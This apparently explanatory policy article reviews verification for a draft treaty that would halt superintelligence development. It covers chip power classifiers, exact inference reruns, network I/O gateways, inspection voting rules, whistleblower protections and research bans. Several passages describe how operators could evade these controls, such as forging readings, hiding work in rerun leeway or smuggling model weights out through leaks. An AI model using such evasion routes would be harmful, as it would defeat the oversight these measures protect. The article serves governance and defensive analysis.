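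All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud customer can't easily forge them, but the owner of the chips could. Rahman and Tajdari say the chip would need a tamper-resistant way to take the readings, signed transmission, and protection for the monitoring software. Those are hardware-enabled mechanisms, so the classifier can't yet replace inspectors where a government controls the data center. Independent power meters might help in the meantime. For 49 workloads on one desktop computer, the researchers compared the reported power with readings from a meter at the wall socket.

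### Rerunning inference exactly

Rerunning declared work would be a simple test if AI chips always gave the same answer, but they seem not to. They round after each addition, so adding a long list of numbers in a different order slightly changes the total. If auditors have to accept approximate matches, a dishonest operator has some room to hide data in the differences or to run undeclared work alongside the declared work.

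Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this variation isn't random. With the same chip model and software, the same inputs gave results that were identical down to the last bit. The exceptions came from a few software routines in which parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finish. To reproduce a result, an auditor needs to know the chip model, the exact parameters, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

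The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese language model. In the most complex part of the model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values. So far, the method covers only NVIDIA hardware and only inference. Training more often uses the routines that give varying results, though deterministic alternatives exist. The program also doesn't yet handle the "mixture-of-experts" design of most frontier models, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Cankaya expects the method to extend to these models.

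Auditors would need to rerun only a sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and auditors pick k at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 reruns give a 96 percent chance, regardless of the total number of records. Cankaya's figures imply that 30 or more server processors could rerun that many requests of typical length in a day.

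A banned run would usually account for a much larger share of the records. On 100,000 H100s, it would take about 12 percent of a day. If the operator had reported that time as inference and records accumulated evenly, rerunning 40 randomly chosen records would have a better than 99 percent chance of exposing the false report. But reruns only test the records an operator hands over, so they would not detect work that the operator never declares.

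### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Inspectors can look for undeclared work by accounting for all the data that enters or leaves a data center. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. (MIRI lists this among its team's papers, although the paper gives other affiliations.) The gateway computes a hash of the data passing through it, a short code that anyone with the data can recompute but that doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later pick some at random and require the owner to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

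The gateway also evens out the timing of the traffic and overwrites technical fields that could carry hidden messages. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the fiber-optic cables, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to its own number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two.

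The gateway makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. It also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that data can't leave another way. The largest remaining leak comes from the leeway allowed in approximate reruns. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns could bring that close to zero, so the two projects depend on each other. The gateway is still a design. Its developers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

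Cankaya combined these parts into a complete system in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026). Devices on the network cables record hashes continuously, and the owner keeps the underlying data. When the inspecting country challenges a hash, the data goes to a sealed room inside the owner's facility, where each country has its own computers. Both sets of computers rerun the work and check whether it was permitted, and nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts agree. Cankaya wants the system to be installable in existing data centers within weeks or months and to cost less than a tenth of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth.

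Having each side bring its own computers avoids a problem that nuclear arms control has never solved. Researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, but Cankaya reports that they failed with all but extremely simple chips. Governments would still have to decide how to treat a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. Dismissing every mismatch as a malfunction would give cheats an excuse, but the treaty would soon collapse if governments treated every one as a violation. Cankaya says the parties need to agree on an escalation procedure in advance but doesn't supply one, and presents the whole system as a working draft for critics to improve.

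*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar system that tolerates inexact reruns. The system measures how well a permitted computation predicts the outgoing data, and treats the unpredicted part as an upper limit on what an operator could have smuggled out.

### How ready the technology is

Outside assessments from 2025 differ more in tone than in substance. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought states could verify rules on AI in data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. States would have to install purpose-built devices in data centers and create a jointly verified data center for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found that methods relying on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) were the most readily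 available. They thought states could probably get around chip features, network taps and sensors until research had made substantial progress.

Both judgments can be true, since one is about what an effort could achieve and the other is about the situation without that effort. They are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage worked on both reports and Scher worked on the first. Baker and colleagues also considered an easier target, the use of thousands of chips for several months, whereas 1,000 H100s could complete a run banned by the treaty in under 12 days.

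The 2026 papers make progress on two problems that Baker and colleagues had identified, exact reruns and network taps, but only exact reruns have a working prototype. For now, Article VII would depend mostly on inspectors inside data centers and the power to switch chips off.

### Military and intelligence sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have data centers above the 16-chip limit, and they will not want foreign inspectors inside. Article VII lets the technical body vary its methods from site to site. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues admit that these differences could hurt the agreement if states see them as unfair.

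Automated monitoring is the least mature part of the plan, and this arrangement would rely on it most at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project. The article makes no exception to the shutdown rule for military sites, so in principle a data center that nobody can verify has to shut down. Neither power seems likely to accept that for its intelligence services. A system that released only hashes and a verdict would ease the problem, but inspectors would still need to check the building's wiring.

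### Dangerous work by existing models

Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. They focused on training because, as of August 2025, existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to substantially advance superintelligence.

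Models have improved a great deal since then, and an agreement signed now would leave the newer ones in use. The authors themselves say that limits on training are not enough once an AI can substantially automate AI development. In its summary of a June 2026 paper by Barnett, MIRI lists the release of models with that ability among the developments that could make restrictions unworkable. Even a model that could not entirely replace human researchers could cause trouble by suggesting better algorithms and testing them in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval. Each success would reduce the computing needed to build a more capable AI.

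Methods for detecting training would not reveal that someone was using a model for AI research. A classifier would correctly label the work as inference, slow cables would not prevent it, and an exact rerun would confirm that the operator had declared it truthfully. Someone would have to read what users asked the model and what it answered. AI companies already do this to catch people seeking help with biological weapons, but the authors are unsure how comprehensive that monitoring is. AI research could be harder to spot because much of it is programming and mathematics, which are also common legitimate uses.

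Cankaya gives this problem more weight than the treaty does. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch, and proposes AI inspectors that would read sampled requests inside the sealed room. No one has yet shown that such inspectors could reliably recognize forbidden research. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI advances far enough before an agreement, verifying inference might become impossible, and Article VII would then require operators to switch the chips off.

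## Detecting hidden sites and banned research

A government that wanted to cheat would do so at an undeclared site, where there would be no inspectors. Article X of the draft relies on intelligence services, informants and short-notice inspections to find such sites. The same tools have to help expose banned research, which may not need a large site.

### Intelligence and informants

Under Article X, each party watches the others with its national technical means, the treaty term for satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. The parties promise not to interfere with each other's systems or deliberately hide anything from them. Scher and colleagues took this wording from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of 33 arms-control treaties by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari,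 found ten promises of non-interference, all in agreements between two countries, and concludes that a multilateral version would be new. That may overstate the novelty, since Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

The draft doesn't require any state to spy, on the expectation that every capable state will do so for its own safety. States can send what they learn to a division of the technical body, which also takes anonymous tips.

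However, the technical body must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. Taken literally, this requirement covers an American report about a hidden Chinese site and the letter from the Chinese engineer who revealed the site. Another paragraph of Article X forbids disclosing a whistleblower's identity unless strictly necessary, and the draft doesn't specify which rule prevails. Until negotiators settle this, anyone with evidence against one of the two powers would be safer taking it directly to the other.

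The whistleblower protections are otherwise strong. They cover employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives at risk. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or harass them, and mistreating them violates the treaty. Confidentiality agreements can't bind them. Other parties must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nothing comparable to protect informants from their own governments.

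The draft doesn't require rewards, which its authors worry could look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Scher (2026) is keener on them in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI considers whistleblower protection an easy step because it needs no new technology. But asylum only helps people who can leave, and a state could confine the staff of a secret project to a guarded site. Rahman likewise gives such programs a low rating against states.

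### Who can block an inspection

A party with credible information about a suspected site can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. If the Executive Council approves, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A day is probably too little time to empty a data center under surveillance, but it is plenty of time to erase files. Inspections will therefore probably be better at finding chips than at proving what they were used for.

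The council must approve challenge inspections by consensus. Since its only members at first are the United States and China, either could block an inspection of itself or of a friendly country. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function" because, without a credible threat of detection, each party may fear that its rivals will cheat. The approval rule largely removes that threat for the two countries most able to build ASI.

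The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its approval rule is nearly the opposite of the convention's. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. They can block it only if they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The council has 41 members, according to *Executive Council*, a page from the OPCW, which runs the convention, so stopping an inspection would take 31 votes.

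The draft gives the accused country much less time to prepare than the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* does, as the table shows.

| | Draft agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Default if the council disagrees | No inspection | Inspection goes ahead |
| Role of the accused country | Can veto if it sits on the council | No vote |
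| Deadline for access | 24 hours after the council's decision | 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, with at least 12 hours' notice before that |
| Inspectors | Accuser and accused both approve them | Director-General chooses them, with none from either country |
| Yearly limit | 20 in each country | None |

The convention also lets the accused country cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors come in. That makes sense at a chemical plant but could defeat the purpose of inspecting a data center. The draft calls for inspectors to take "absolute care" with secrets but has no detailed rules of this kind, so negotiators would have to write them.

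If a council of only the United States and China copied the convention's voting rule, neither could vote when one accused the other, so nobody could stop the inspection. Every request by one power against the other would succeed, up to the yearly limit. That would make inspections credible, but it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to it. Scher's 2026 paper suggests a possible compromise for international search warrants, in which an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted makes the decision.

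A better voting rule might not be enough, because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors find that countries tend not to request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose triggering inspections automatically when monitoring data show an anomaly, so that no government has to make the accusation. This could work for a mismatch in a chip register or unexplained electricity use, but it would help less with a small hidden site that leaves no trace in the data.

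### What a country can do if its request fails

Under Article XI, a country can demand an explanation from the one it suspects, which must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. The council can order extra monitoring, call for sanctions or make a violator give up hardware, but those decisions also need consensus, so an accused country that sits on the council can block them.

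After that, the accuser has to act alone. It can step up its spying, restrict trade, deny visas or appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. If it has credible evidence of a project to build ASI, Article XII lets it use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, without the council's prior approval. The council reviews such actions afterward, but a member that carried one out could veto a finding against itself. A country can also leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it must hand over or disable its covered chips and chipmaking equipment.

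The draft therefore has few steps between asking a question and using coercion. A veto would look suspicious, but an innocent government might also veto an inspection to protect a military secret, and its rival would struggle to tell the difference. This seems a worse weakness than most of the technical gaps, because an unresolved suspicion could lead to an attack on a country that was complying.

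### How many inspections are enough

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

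The draft's limit of 20 visits is also a guess. Whether it is enough depends on how well intelligence narrows the search. If 100 sites look equally suspicious and only one is real, 20 visits have a one in five chance of finding it. Clusters of a few dozen chips could be in almost any building, so even a much higher limit wouldn't help much without a good tip.

Quotas normally protect a country from harassment by its rivals. China and the United States hardly need that protection under the draft because they have a veto. The quota matters more to the other members, which have no veto.

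Raising the limit would also have a drawback. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that a rival can use the same access that reassures it to learn where to strike in a war. Inspectors visiting a military data center could confirm that nobody is training a banned model there, but they could also learn what the armed forces use the center for. Daley thinks better AI analysis makes this problem worse, because inspectors could infer more from the same visit.

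### Why the agreement also restricts research

Limits on chips become less effective as algorithms improve. The draft's estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the number of chips needed would fall from 16 to one in four halvings, or 34 months. At the draft's rounded rate of threefold a year, it would take 30 months.

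The 2024 figure is still in wide use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold but calls its method quite unreliable. Scher's own newer estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is about twentyfold for the coming year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower estimate of only 1.6-fold when training data and model size stay the same.

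If the chip limit had to fall in step with these rates, it would drop below a single H100 after the following times.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until the 16-chip limit falls below one chip |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 5.9 years |
| 3-fold (the draft's figure) | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 14 months |
| 20-fold | 11 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months |

These rates describe a field in which thousands of people work openly, so the table shows what would happen if a research ban had no effect. Even the slowest rate would make the chip limit ineffective well within the decades that the authors think a halt might last.

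Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains might come from better training data, which would help explain why Gundlach's figure is so low. If so, a ban confined to algorithms could miss much of the progress, though the draft counts selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models.

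Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than about a steady decline, which at least gives governments time to adjust. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A second advance of that size would let about two chips do the work of 16, and it might come with little warning. Someone might also find an approach unlike current machine learning that needs far less hardware.

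Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on spreading training across unmonitored sites, designing better AI chips and finding new ways to make them. The technical body sorts this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or host. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, remains legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. This distinction will be hard to make, because a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train any model.

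### Keeping track of researchers

Article IX requires each government to set up an agency that knows the researchers whose work comes close to restricted research, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials can also interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related areas, check where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organizations such as former AI developers. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center used a gentler method, paying Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

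Abecassis and his co-authors think this is feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. The contributor lists for six leading models add up to 2,708 names. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Wider definitions soon include too many people to manage. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

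Two intelligence services could easily interview 5,000 people. The interviews may not reveal much about a secret government project, though, because the draft allows the researcher's own state to oversee them. This oversight is meant to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers, but few people would confess to a state crime in front of that state's officials. Employment checks might reveal more, since a rival would probably notice if 50 well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing.

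Scher and colleagues admit that a project with only a few researchers and ordinary hardware could be harder to detect. The 2026 paper by Scher supports this concern with a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. These figures are half the number of chips a state must register and a tenth of the computing that requires approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

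There are two reasons for more optimism. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden group would eventually need more chips to know whether its ideas worked at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this, finding that some of the most important innovations bring much larger gains at large scale. Most researchers would also presumably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

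If progress slowed in proportion to effort, then with 10 percent of the effort remaining, the 2.5 years in the table would become about 25. At the twentyfold rate, 11 months would become about nine years. The true times could be shorter, since the people who continued might be unusually able or have government support. On these numbers, an imperfect ban would still delay progress a great deal, but not necessarily for the decades the authors want.

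### Which checks on research are ready

Scher's paper lists 28 measures for verifying a research ban but doesn't specify what the ban should cover. Whistleblower channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be easy to introduce, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the best ways to find covert projects. It would also be easy to have several employees sign statements that their organization is complying, but this wouldn't stop a competent cheater.

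Scher favors automated checks for organizations that operate openly. An AI could read a company's code and report only whether it contained a banned method, keeping trade secrets from foreign inspectors. Similar tools already look for bugs. Inspectors would still need proof that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Reviewing the larger training runs for unfamiliar methods would also help by stopping a hidden group from using monitored data centers to scale up its discoveries.

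Other measures need much more work:

- Inspectors can't yet reliably confirm which data a developer used to train a model, and it is hard to define a forbidden improvement in data.
- Restricting chips to approved models resembles the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.
- Lie detectors are unproven as a screening tool, although American intelligence agencies use them. Scher would treat a result only as a reason to investigate further.

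Scher accepts that some of the 28 may prove undesirable, but doesn't say which. Monitoring software on researchers' devices and sting operations that tempt people to join fake projects seem likely candidates. Both could catch violators, but a government could easily use them against people it disliked.

Automation could make much of this obsolete. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A list of 5,000 people would then be little use, because a hidden project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. One small advantage is that closely monitoring an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

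### The risk of abuse by governments

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking researchers, centralizing computing and banning publications are also useful to an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, possibly only one to ten people, might gain unrivaled power. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency could limit abuse.

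The comparison with superintelligence is persuasive if superintelligence is close and would concentrate power as the authors expect. But it doesn't help a researcher whose government uses the treaty as a pretext. Articles VIII to X protect whistleblowers, include confidentiality provisions and require proportionate penalties, though the authors think the penalties may need to be severe. The articles set no specific limits on how a state may watch its own scientists. Scher's 2026 paper is more direct about the danger and lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the possible misuses. Treaty limits on domestic surveillance would be a better answer than the comparison, though governments that already repress their critics might ignore them.

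### The cost of waiting

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. The paper describes 15 ways this might happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Governments could reverse four, including the refusal of inspections and the political influence of AI companies. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. The other five would be almost impossible: better algorithms, new approaches to AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can operate by itself.

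Barnett defines dangerous models broadly, including any that could substantially help develop a more dangerous successor. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Its parameters might fill about a terabyte of storage, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival. The agreement would then require monitoring what people ran on very small clusters, which the draft was designed to avoid.

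Nobody can predict when this point will come, so Barnett recommends acting early. The first steps would fall well short of a halt: tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing ways to monitor chip use, requiring AI companies to report what their models can do, and sharing information between the United States and China. A government unsure about a treaty could take most of these steps anyway. But the uncertainty about timing also means Barnett can't show that the point is still ahead, and each new generation of models makes that harder to assume.
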